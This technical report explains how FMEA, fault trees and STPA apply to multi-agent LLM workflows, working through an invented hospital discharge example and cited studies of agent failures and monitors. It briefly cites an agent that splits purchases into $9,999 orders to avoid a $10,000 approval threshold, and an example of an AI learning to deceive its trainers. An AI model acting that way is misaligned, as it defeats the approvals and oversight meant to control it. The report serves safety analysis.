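# Hazard analysis for multi-agent AI workflows whose control flow is chosen at runtime

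## What does it mean for an agent workflow to have no fixed control flow?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that works out how a system could cause harm, usually before it is used. Engineers developed its established methods for aircraft, missiles and industrial plants, whose parts and connections they could draw. For many AI workflows, they cannot complete such a drawing in advance because a language model chooses the next step while the workflow is running.

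Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps and the conditions under which it branches. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the control flow as code, and someone else can read that code and list the paths through it. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, says in Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* that agents have "control flow driven by the LLM [large language model] itself". Much of an agent's code is a loop that gives the model the goal and the results so far, carries out whatever call the model returns, and repeats. You can't tell from reading the loop which calls the model will make, or in what order.

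### Agents, routes and traces

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function an agent can call to read or change something outside itself, for example to query a database or send an email. The orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task and decides which agents act next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, uses "workflow" for systems that follow code paths written in advance and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Most people use "workflow" for both, and this report does too because many systems mix the two.

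The route is the sequence of agents and tools actually called in one run. The trace is the fuller record of that run, with its messages, decisions and tool calls. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, give both a mathematical form. At step *t* the agent whose turn it is produces an action *a*ₜ, which is a random draw from a probability distribution:

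*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *C*ₜ, *M*ₜ)

Here *C*ₜ is that agent's own context (its instructions, the conversation, its working notes), *M*ₜ is the memory it shares with the other agents, and π is how likely the model is to choose each action given *C*ₜ and *M*ₜ. The action yields an observation *o*, such as a database reply or an error code, and the system moves to a new state *s*. A whole run is the sequence τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ), where *t* is the last step.

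Two consequences matter for safety. Because each action is sampled, the same request can produce different routes on different days. An early observation also feeds into every later choice, so a slow server or a half-empty reply at the second step can change which agents run at the fifth. Paduraru and colleagues note that engineers normally store only a filtered version of the trace, with identifiers and redacted parameters, to avoid keeping sensitive material. In a hospital, that filter could remove the detail an investigator needs.

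### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as injury to a patient. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, a level crossing with its barriers up while a train approaches is a hazard, and it leads to a loss if a car is on the tracks. The railway cannot control where the car is, but it can control the barriers, so engineers focus their analysis on the hazard.

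A hazard is different from a failure mode or a risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure mode as the specific mechanism through which a system can fail, and a risk as a failure mode together with its probability and the severity of its consequences. A hazard can exist without a failure in this sense, because several parts can each work as their makers intended and still combine to leave the system in a dangerous state. The paper makes the same point about agents when it says that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

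### Four levels of runtime choice

Workflows differ in how much they leave for the model to decide at runtime, while the system is running, rather than fixing it at design time, before the system is used. The four levels below are this reference's own ordering, although the first three correspond to patterns in Anthropic's guide.

At level 1 the order of steps is fixed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, describes an organisation that uses agents to help clinicians obtain insurance approval. The system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

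At level 2, a router picks one of several branches, all written by the developer. For example, when a customer writes to a shop, a model classifies the message as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and the message follows the branch for that category.

At level 3, an orchestrator decides the order in which to use a fixed set of agents and tools. Anthropic's example is a coding product that has to change several files. The number of files and the changes to each depend on the request, so the developer cannot list the subtasks in advance and leaves the orchestrator to determine them.

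At Level 4, the set of agents and tools is not fixed either, because agents can create other agents or find new tools. An orchestrator researching a company might find filings in a language none of its agents handles and write instructions for a new translator agent. Reid and colleagues describe frameworks that assemble a group of agents this way, giving each a role prompt derived from the shared goal. They also describe networks in which agents have to discover agents they did not know about at the start.

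The levels are not cleanly separated. In the insurance system, the three steps always run in the same order, but the agent inside each step completes its subtask on its own. The system is level 1 if an analyst looks only at the sequence of steps, but it may be level 3 within a step. How much this matters depends on the tools available in that step. Free choice over when to issue a prescription matters far more than free choice over how to search a document store. Developers often mix levels on purpose. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), reports a practical shift towards systems in which the developer specifies the permitted transitions and the model makes local decisions.

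### How much runtime choice is in use

The available surveys count agents, steps or service calls but don't sort systems by these four levels, so any answer is partly inference. The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had defined the task sequence beforehand. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, in a sandbox isolated so that mistakes do no outside damage. Among the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five.

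That puts most of them at levels 1 and 2, at least when viewed from the outside. The figure of 16 probably overstates how much control flow was fixed, because it includes systems like the insurance one, where agents run freely inside fixed steps. The researchers also recruited partly through their professional networks, and they warn against treating their numbers as fixed prevalence estimates. The data are now about a year old.

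More recent figures show that agent use is growing, but not how freely the agents run. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. About two in ten organisations, and 31% of the larger ones, were scaling coding agents, which may be the most relevant finding here. Coding is the standard example of work whose subtasks nobody can list in advance, so a good part of that use is likely to be at level 3.

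Datadog, which sells monitoring software, measured usage among its own customers rather than surveying them. The share of organisations using agent frameworks, the ready-made libraries for building such systems, rose from about 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% at the start of 2026. Yet 59% of requests to agentic applications led to a single service call, and only 18% led to three or more. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, 51% of respondents reported agents in live use, but only 24% had deployed something that met the report's definition of a true agent. ChapsVision sells products in this market, so its definition deserves some caution.

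Organisations also seem to limit agents' autonomy deliberately. Researchers interviewed practitioners at 25 organisations for the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), and a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), reports that none had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy. Human approval was usual before irreversible actions such as making payments or deleting data. Control after launch seems weaker. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending in real time* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median enterprise in a survey by the news site VentureBeat ran three orchestration platforms at once, and that 21% could not stop runaway agent spending as it happened. An analyst at a company with three platforms may have to piece together the control flow from all of them before starting the analysis.

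Level 3 is therefore in use and probably growing, most visibly in software, but medical systems like those Pan and colleagues describe keep a fixed outer sequence. None of these sources counts level 4 separately.

### The discharge example

The discharge example is an invented hospital workflow, simple enough to try every method on. A patient is about to go home, and an orchestrator has the task of preparing the medicines. It can call four agents:

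- The records agent reads the patient's record, with its allergies, test results and current prescriptions. No other agent has access to the record.
- The interaction-check agent looks for medicines that are dangerous in combination.
- The dosing agent works out how much of each medicine the patient should take.
- The messaging agent writes to the ward doctor, the family doctor and the patient.

The orchestrator also has one tool with consequences outside the computer, which sends orders to the pharmacy. The loss is harm to a patient from a wrong medicine or dose. The hazard is an order sent without being checked against the current record.

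Suppose the records agent reads the record at nine in the morning, and the dosing agent calculates a correct dose for someone with healthy kidneys. At noon a blood test shows that the patient's kidney function has dropped, so the body will clear the medicine more slowly. At one o'clock the orchestrator, whose context holds a complete set of results from the morning, sends the order. The hazard exists even though each of the four agents did its job. If the blood test had come back normal, the same route would have created the same hazard, but the patient would have been unharmed.

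The number of possible routes follows from simple counting. If the orchestrator makes one call, it has four choices. If it makes two, it has 4 × 4 = 16, since it may call the same agent twice. With up to six calls the total is

4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460.

For *m* agents and at most *n* calls, the formula is *m*(*m*ⁿ − 1)/(*m* − 1). Allowing ten calls instead of six raises the total to 1,398,100. These figures also undercount what can happen, because they leave out when the order goes to the pharmacy, what the messages contain, and any calls that run in parallel.

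Many of these routes are harmless, and an orchestrator with sensible instructions will heavily favour a few of them. Others are clearly dangerous. A route that never calls the records agent draws on only three agents, and there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 such routes, exactly a fifth of the total. If the orchestrator sends an order on any of them, the hazard has occurred. That fifth is a share of the possible routes, and how often a real model would skip the record has to be measured separately. Some of the remaining routes are also unsafe, as the blood test example shows.

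The same hospital could build the workflow at any of the four levels:

| Level | Discharge workflow at this level | Possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records, interaction check, dosing and messaging, always in that order | 1 |
| 2 | A router picks one of three listed branches: medicines unchanged, dose changed, medicine added | 3 |
| 3 | The orchestrator calls any of the four agents in any order, up to six times | 5,460 |
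| 4 | The orchestrator can also create helper agents | No upper bound |

At level 4, even with the limit of six calls, nobody can list the possible routes at design time, because nobody knows yet how many helpers there will be or what they will do. One helper brings the total to five agents and 19,530 routes, while six helpers bring it to ten agents and 1,111,110 routes.

### What the three methods need to start

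A hospital cannot replace the analysis with testing, because acceptable accident rates in medicine and transport are too low to show up in a trial of reasonable size. If 1,000 discharges pass without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence bound of three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would injure about 60 patients annually. The 1,000 runs would also cover at most 1,000 of the 5,460 routes, and in practice far fewer.

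Safety-critical sectors therefore want an argument about what could cause harm, as well as test results, before anyone is exposed to the risk. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists hazard analysis as a form of safety evidence, alongside formal constraints and runtime monitors, and presents the graded certification used in aviation and automotive engineering as a model for agents. It also distinguishes agents from earlier automation by their ability to create and carry out new sequences of actions. Each of the main hazard analysis methods starts from a description of the system, which such sequences can make out of date.

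In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works from a list of parts or steps and notes how each can fail and what follows. At level 3, the list of agents is still complete, but the effects of a failure depend on which agent acts next. A wrong body weight from the records agent leads to a wrong dose if the dosing agent uses it, but at worst to a confusing letter if only the messaging agent does. At level 4, the list of agents is also incomplete.

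A fault tree traces one unwanted event, here the unchecked order, back to combinations of causes. Those combinations differ from route to route. On one route, the cause is an out-of-date record. On another, the orchestrator never requested the record. A route that no one anticipated may introduce a cause that is missing from the tree.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works from a control structure, a map of who commands whom and what feedback each controller receives. A level 3 orchestrator decides during the run which agents to command and whose results to read, so the map can show only the possible connections. At level 4, the orchestrator might create a helper at the fifth call and give it instructions and the pharmacy tool. The analyst's map would then lack a controller that can send orders.

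## Can FMEA list the failures of agents that are chosen at runtime?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can give a hospital a useful list of failures as long as the set of agents is fixed. It is much worse at showing which of those failures matter most, because that depends on the route, which the orchestrator chooses only at runtime.

### Filling in the table

An FMEA is a table with one row for each way a part can fail. For the dosing agent in the discharge example, a row could contain these entries:

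- Item: the dosing agent.
- Function: work out how much of each medicine the patient should take.
- Failure mode: the dose is too high.
- Effect: the patient takes an overdose.
- Cause: the agent reads a weight in pounds as kilograms, which makes a weight-based dose 2.2 times too large.
- Existing control: the ward doctor reads a draft before anyone acts on it.

One item usually needs several rows, since the dose could also be too low, missing, or meant for a different medicine. The reasoning always runs from a failure to its consequences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that FMEA focuses on individual components and functions.

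The team then gives each row three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection runs the opposite way from what the name suggests, so a 10 means that the existing controls would almost never catch the failure in time. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

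The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the highest numbers. The ranking is strictly part of an extension called FMECA (the C stands for criticality), but many engineers use "FMEA" for both.

### Why the ranking is unreliable

The scores rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, even though multiplying the scores assumes it is.

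Gaius' *FMEA Framework*, part of the documentation for a software platform that runs AI models and agents, gives the same score to a hardware error in a graphics processor (10 × 2 × 3 = 60) and a model that has become slow to respond (4 × 5 × 3 = 60). Overheating to a critical temperature has a severity of 9 but scores 54, so it ranks below the slow model. The platform automatically repairs any failure that scores up to 100, so all three are in the same tier.

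Small choices about the scale can also reorder the list. If the team raises the hardware error's occurrence score from 2 to 3, its priority number rises from 60 to 90, even though the error is still rated rarer than the slow response, which scores 5. The three scores can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products, so ties are common too.

If the team had real quantities, it could multiply the probability of a failure, the probability that the controls miss it, and the harm it does to get the expected harm. Multiplying ranks doesn't give this, because ranks aren't proportional to the quantities they represent. On many occurrence scales, each step up means a failure several times as frequent. If each step meant ten times, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would multiply the frequency by 100 but only double the priority number.

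In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority and gives severity the most weight. The table fixes the arithmetic, but someone still has to supply the scores. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a newer scoring scheme for agents, but the scheme still relies on values that experts assign and treats the main terms as independent.

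### One dosing error, two scores

Suppose the dosing agent calculates an overdose. On one route, the orchestrator passes the result to the messaging agent, which sends a draft to the ward doctor. On another, the orchestrator sends the order straight to the pharmacy. The dosing agent makes the mistake equally often on either route, so the occurrence rating stays the same.

| | Draft goes to the doctor | Order goes to the pharmacy |
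|---|---|---|
| Effect | The doctor corrects the dose and the discharge is late | The patient takes an overdose |
| Severity | 3 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 4 |
| Detection | 3 | 8 |
| RPN | 36 | 288 |

A stricter analyst would raise the draft's severity from 3 to 9, the same as on the other route, because a tired doctor might miss the error and the patient would then take the same overdose. The draft would then score 9 × 4 × 3 = 108. The other route's score would be less than three times as high, down from eight times, but the scores would still differ because only one route includes the doctor's check. The score therefore depends on the route as well as the agent.

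In that case, it is hard to choose one severity score for the dosing agent. Averaging the two scores makes little sense because they are ranks, and the analyst would also need to know how often the orchestrator takes each route. A cautious analyst would score every agent by its worst route. Three of the four agents would then have a severity of 9, because a wrong weight from the records agent, a missed interaction and a wrong dose can all end in a harmful order. Those scores would be little help to the hospital in deciding where to start.

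### What happens as the orchestrator gets more freedom

At level 1, where the order of steps is fixed, FMEA works about as well as it does on a production line. Each agent's output always goes to the same place, so the analyst can trace a failure to its final effect.

At level 2, the analyst has to write the effects separately for each of the three branches and add the router as a new item. The router could send a patient whose dose has changed down the "medicines unchanged" branch, where every agent might then do its job correctly. The analysis takes more work, but the table can still be complete.

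At level 3, the list of items is complete, but the list of effects is not. The 5,460 possible routes contain 30,948 agent calls in total, so a table with one row per call would be too long for any team to write, even with only one failure mode per agent. A practical shortcut is to record where each agent's output can go next. Each of the four agents can feed the other three or the pharmacy order, which makes 16 connections. This covers the immediate effects but misses errors that change form. For example, once the dosing agent has turned a wrong weight into a plausible dose, the interaction-check agent cannot detect the original mistake.

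The orchestrator should also have rows. "Sends the order without requesting the patient's record" is a valid failure mode that covers all 1,092 routes that leave out the records agent. FMEA can therefore capture some failures of runtime choice, but the analyst still has to estimate how often they happen.

At level 4, the list of items is open-ended. A failure mode is a departure from an item's function, and the orchestrator writes a helper agent's function during the run. The analyst could add a general row for "a helper returns a wrong result", but its effect could be anything from a spelling mistake to a fatal order.

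### Occurrence changes with the model and the cases

An engineer can often look up a failure rate for a valve or a relay, but there is no such data sheet for a language model agent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much the failure rate varies when an agent's role stays the same. Their agent read saved images of web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and returned the official hazard statements for a substance. They gave it nine substances, ten times each, with the same prompt, and tried three different models.

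For substances with two or more hazard statements, the agent failed in 0 of 70 runs with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 69 with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 30 of 70 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of the kind companies run on their own computers. An FMEA would put all three results in the same row. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better, but a team that changes models still can't assume its old occurrence score holds.

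The failure rate also depends on the mix of cases. None of the models failed on substances with a single hazard statement. The Qwen agent's observed rate on the harder substances implies failures in about 34% of requests if four-fifths of them concern those substances, and about 9% if only a fifth do. All seven Gemini failures came from one substance. Similarly, a dosing agent tested mostly on healthy adults could look safe but do much worse on a ward full of older patients with weak kidneys.

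Even a perfect test record leaves a lot of uncertainty about the failure rate, which a single occurrence score does not show. Tunctürk and colleagues replaced the single failure rate with a range of estimates, each based on different starting assumptions. For GPT-5-mini, which never failed, the estimates ranged from 0.05% to 3.6% when they counted every run separately. Repeated runs on the same substance are not really independent evidence, and when they counted substances instead, the range widened to between 0.4% and 33.5%.

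The rate of each failure can also change after the analysis is finished, if someone edits an agent's prompt or the provider updates the model. Tunctürk and colleagues called two of their models by a general name instead of specifying a dated version. A hospital that did the same could end up with an outdated FMEA without changing anything in its own workflow.

Gaius adjusts its scores after each repair to keep them current. The idea is sensible, but one rule looks wrong. It lowers the occurrence score when a repair is quick and successful, although a failure that is easy to fix may happen just as often as before.

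### Harm without a failed part

In the blood test example, every agent did its job and the order was still unsafe. An analyst who asks how each agent could fail may never consider that case.

Reid and colleagues describe a similar case during a power cut. An agent that manages the grid tells a communications agent that a substation is "stable". The grid agent means that the substation is no longer about to collapse but is still too fragile for a full load. The communications agent takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

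FMEA can partly deal with this if the analyst treats the message between the agents as a separate item. "The receiver understands 'stable' as 'repaired'" then becomes a failure mode. But the analyst has to think of each misunderstanding, and agents that write to each other in ordinary language can misunderstand almost any word.

Another of their examples is harder to fit into the table. A forecasting agent at a shop correctly spots a craze for old games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand. The inventory agent places huge orders while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Demand collapses, and the shop is left with a warehouse of consoles it can't sell. The forecast reaches both agents intact and each responds sensibly to the information it has, but the two responses together cause the harm. An analyst could add rows for pairs of actions, but the number of pairs grows quickly and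 their timing also matters. Cases like this are one of the main reasons engineers developed STPA.

### Can published catalogues fill in the rows?

If analysts forget possible failures, a ready-made list should help. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They developed it by closely reading 150 traces, and the human annotators agreed strongly (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. The 14 failure modes fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results.

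Adding some of these modes would improve the hospital's table straight away. One is failing to ask for clarification, as when the dosing agent receives a weight without a unit and guesses the unit.

But MAST defines a "failure" as a missed task, so it leaves out harm caused by tasks that are completed. A benchmark that checked only whether the orchestrator prepared and sent the order would count the blood test case as a success. The frequencies in MAST can't be used as occurrence scores either, because Cemri and colleagues found that the pattern of failures varies with the model and the system's design. They also don't claim that their list of failures is exhaustive. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched three failures from forecasting tasks to MAST. Two fitted well, but the third, in which agents settled on a midpoint between their views,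 did not fit any single entry cleanly.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a more specialised list of failures and allows several labels for the same failure, because causes often interact. This is awkward for FMEA, where each row normally follows one failure.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines faults in the software underlying AI agents. It selects 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code fixes in 40 projects and sorts them into 34 types. The most common root cause was a mismatch in data formats, with 101 cases. An FMEA team could use these findings to fill in the "cause" column. For example, the software in one project mishandled missing values, so a hospital could ask what its dosing agent would do if a kidney test result were blank.

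Only six faults in the catalogue concerned coordination, and these were mostly about timing, such as parallel outputs arriving in the wrong order. This is partly because of the sample, in which 234 faults came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. Someone also has to notice a bug to report it, so failures that look like success are probably missing. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, 122 said that the catalogue broadly matched their experience, but several named coordination as a gap. One wrote that "the biggest problems come from coordination between agents". Another said that many failures involve output that looks correct but is logically wrong.

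Reid and colleagues cover much of that gap with six failure modes that arise between agents:

- Cascading reliability failures, where later agents build on an early mistake. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and three other agents buy materials, rearrange a factory and book trucks to match.
- Communication failures, like the one at the substation.
- Monoculture collapse, where agents built on similar models fail on the same input.
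- Conformity bias, where agents agree with a confident mistake and reinforce it.
- Deficient theory of mind, where an agent doesn't anticipate what others know or will do. The games consoles are their example.
- Mixed motive dynamics, where agents with different targets work against each other. One agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999 because anything over $10,000 needs approval.

The last example suggests asking whether the orchestrator in the discharge workflow would split an order in two if the hospital required approval above a certain dose. Reid and colleagues deliberately leave out severity because it depends on where the system is used. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) does pair failure modes with hazards, but its categories, such as service disruption and inappropriate content, are too broad for a hospital to work out what would happen to a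 patient.

The catalogues therefore work best as checklists for the failure mode and cause columns. The analyst still has to work out the effects, the controls and all three scores for the particular system.

Nobody seems to have published a full FMEA of a deployed agent system, though hospitals or companies may have private ones. Touzet and colleagues give one example row, about an AI system that learns to deceive the people who train it. The Gaius documentation comes closer. It gives a total of 34 failure modes and scores for 21 of them, including agents that fail to reach a consensus or get stuck in a loop. But it has no columns for causes or effects, and its severity score measures whether the platform stays available, so a fatal dose could score 1 if the server kept running.

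### FMEA as a filter for monitoring

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used FMEA's severity classes to decide which findings from automatic monitors a person should look at, rather than to predict failures at design time.

They tested this on a simulated financial audit, in which the system processed bundles of documents from 120 invented companies. For 100 of the companies, they ran it once on clean documents and once on a version with a planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date. The other 20 had only a clean run, which made 220 runs in all. Findings in the two most serious of four classes went to a person, and software tracked the rest.

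The monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 243 went to people. A fault in the simulator caused 220 of those 243, leaving 23. The simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS, so one monitor checked for 20 documents in every run and found 10. Boston and colleagues disclose this and point out that excluding the faulty findings increases the reduction from 43-fold to 445-fold.

Neither number shows that people saw the right findings. The monitors could not tell the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. The audit system was treating every document as an invoice, which set off about 46 findings per run whatever the documents contained. Boston and colleagues conclude that developers should repair such basic defects before they try to detect individual errors. That seems right, but the defect also meant that the experiment couldn't show whether the severity filter would catch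 a serious error.

The filter also used only severity. Boston and colleagues planned to include probability and exposure (how widely a failure spreads), but those need data from real use. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, a vendor in this area. The system was a staged pipeline, so the study provides little evidence about orchestrators that choose their own route.

Each monitor also had a suggested severity before the runs began. If the hospital did the same, a monitor for excessive doses would assign the same severity to an overdose in a doctor's draft as to one in a pharmacy order. The trace records where the dose went, so a monitor that read it could distinguish the 36 from the 288, although by then the pharmacy might already have the order.

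## Can a fault tree be drawn when the route is not known in advance?

Engineers can draw a fault tree for a workflow whose route is chosen at runtime if they can name the choices that matter for safety and enter them as causes. The tree is incomplete if the orchestrator can take a route that nobody thought of. Even a complete tree can give the wrong probabilities if it treats agent failures as independent, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

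Fault trees work in the opposite direction from FMEA, starting with the unwanted event and tracing back to its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale application. The study's analysts split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

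### From the unwanted event to its causes

The unwanted event at the top of the tree is called the top event. The gates below it show how causes combine. An AND gate means all the causes under it have to occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The analyst keeps splitting causes down to basic events, which aren't split further.

For the discharge example, take the top event to be "the patient goes home with a wrong dose". Suppose the interaction-check agent also compares each dose with the usual range, and a human pharmacist looks at every order. With invented probabilities, the tree is:

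- The patient goes home with a wrong dose (AND)
  - The dosing agent calculates a wrong dose: 0.02
  - The check doesn't stop it (OR)
    - The orchestrator skips the check: 0.05
    - The check would miss the error: 0.1
  - The pharmacist misses the error: 0.2

A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, defines a cut set as minimal if no smaller combination of its events would also cause the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets. Both contain the wrong dose and the pharmacist's failure to catch it. The third event is the orchestrator skipping the check in one set and the check missing the error in the other. Since each set has three events, no single failure is enough to harm the patient. An analyst can learn this without any probabilities.

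If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of its inputs. At an OR gate with inputs *a* and *b*, it is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The OR gate here gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. The top event therefore has a probability of 0.02 × 0.145 × 0.2 = 0.00058, or about 12 wrong doses a year in a hospital with 20,000 discharges.

### Adding up the routes

Splitting the same calculation by route shows where the risk comes from. If the orchestrator calls the check, a wrong dose gets through with probability 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004. If it skips the check, the probability is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. With 5% of runs skipping it, the total is

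0.95 × 0.0004 + 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.00058.

Those 5% of runs carry about a third of the risk. If the orchestrator skips the check in 20% of runs, the total rises to 0.00112 and the share to 71%, although every agent is exactly as reliable as before. The general form is

P(top event) = Σ P(route) × P(top event | route),

where the sum runs over all routes and the second factor is the probability of the top event on that route.

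A team can group the 5,460 routes at level 3 by how they treat the dose, instead of drawing a separate tree for each. Of these routes, 3,402 call both the dosing agent and the interaction-check agent. On exactly half of those, the last dosing call comes after the last check, so the orchestrator could recalculate the dose and send a figure that no agent has checked. The groups should therefore depend on whether the interaction-check agent checked the final dose, which the team can read from the traces.

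How the agents are connected can also greatly change the second factor. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks, because the evidence could arrive by another path. Agents in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%.

The closest published calculation is by Tunctürk and colleagues, who add up failure probabilities over classes of request instead of routes. They assigned 20% of the weight to substances with one hazard statement and 80% to all others. When they varied the 20% between 5% and 35%, the range of possible failure rates for their system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They leave workflows with conditional routing to future work.

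### Routes missing from the list

The sum is complete only if the listed routes cover everything the orchestrator can do. Otherwise it lacks a term:

P(unlisted route) × P(top event | unlisted route).

Analysts can easily hide this gap by scaling the probabilities of the listed routes to add up to 100%. If they do, they are assuming that the unlisted routes are, on average, as safe as the listed ones.

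Suppose the hospital reads 1,000 traces and every one fits a listed group. The true share of unlisted routes could still be as high as 0.3%. On the very pessimistic assumption that every run on such a route ends in a wrong dose, the total would be about 0.0036, six times the original estimate. If the pharmacist sees every order whatever the route, and still catches four errors in five, the total is at most about 0.0012. But the pharmacist may be worse at spotting unfamiliar errors.

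At levels 1 and 2, software can extract the list of routes from the code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, built a tool that does this and looks for faults in the resulting graph. On a test set of 135 faulty workflows, it found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It can find loops with no exit, like the one in which two agents handed work back and forth until they had run up a $47,000 bill.

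The tool works because the developer fixes the graph when writing the code. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that organises the work through free-form prompting may skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. At level 3, the analyst therefore has to build the list from traces and imagination. At level 4, the orchestrator can add to it after the analyst has finished.

Even a fixed design can contain a route that its analysts leave out. Tunctürk and colleagues used a program to combine their three models' answers by keeping each hazard statement that a majority reported. The combined answer was wrong in one of 90 runs. In that run, a server error had removed one model, so the program kept only statements that both remaining models reported, and one of them left out a statement. The failure model did not include this fallback to two models.

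### Agents that make the same mistake

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.1 assumes that the check is as good at catching the dosing agent's errors as errors from other sources. If both agents run on the same model, they may misread the same guideline in the same way. If the check then misses half of the dosing agent's errors, the probability on the checked route rises fivefold, to 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002.

| Runs that skip the check | Check misses 10% of errors | Check misses 50% of errors |
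|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 0.00058 | 0.0021 |
| 20% | 0.00112 | 0.0024 |
| All | 0.004 | 0.004 |

This changes what the hospital should fix. Cutting the skipped runs from 20% to none reduces the risk by almost two-thirds if the check is independent, but by only a sixth if the model is shared. In the shared case, a different checker would help much more.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical model of when teams of agents help, gives a formula for how much a shared cause of error weakens a checker. If a checker normally catches a share *q* of errors, and ρ is the probability that the checker shares the cause of the error, its effective catch rate is *q*(1 − ρ). A ρ of about 0.44 lowers a 90% catch rate to 50%.

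*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on answering questions about medical images and then judging whether answers were correct. When the models judged their own wrong answers, they accepted 71% on average. In a separate test, each model judged wrong answers from the other five as well, without knowing which model had produced them. The odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own. For a checker that misses 10% of other models' errors, that difference would mean missing between 20% and 49% of its own. A miss rate of half is just above that range, though the result may not carry over to larger models or to dosing.

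*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents failed together on simulated retail and financial tasks, using fixed code to score the results. One agent handed its work to the other, and both ran on the same small Mistral model. One failed 39% of the 6,000 tasks and the other failed 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time.

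Some of that overlap could come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's output. Replacing the second agent's model with one from Google weakened the link, but the two agents still failed together on 33% of tasks, against an expected 14%. Some tasks may be hard for every model. The experiment also measured agents failing at their own tasks, which isn't quite the same as a checker missing another agent's error.

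Using several different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

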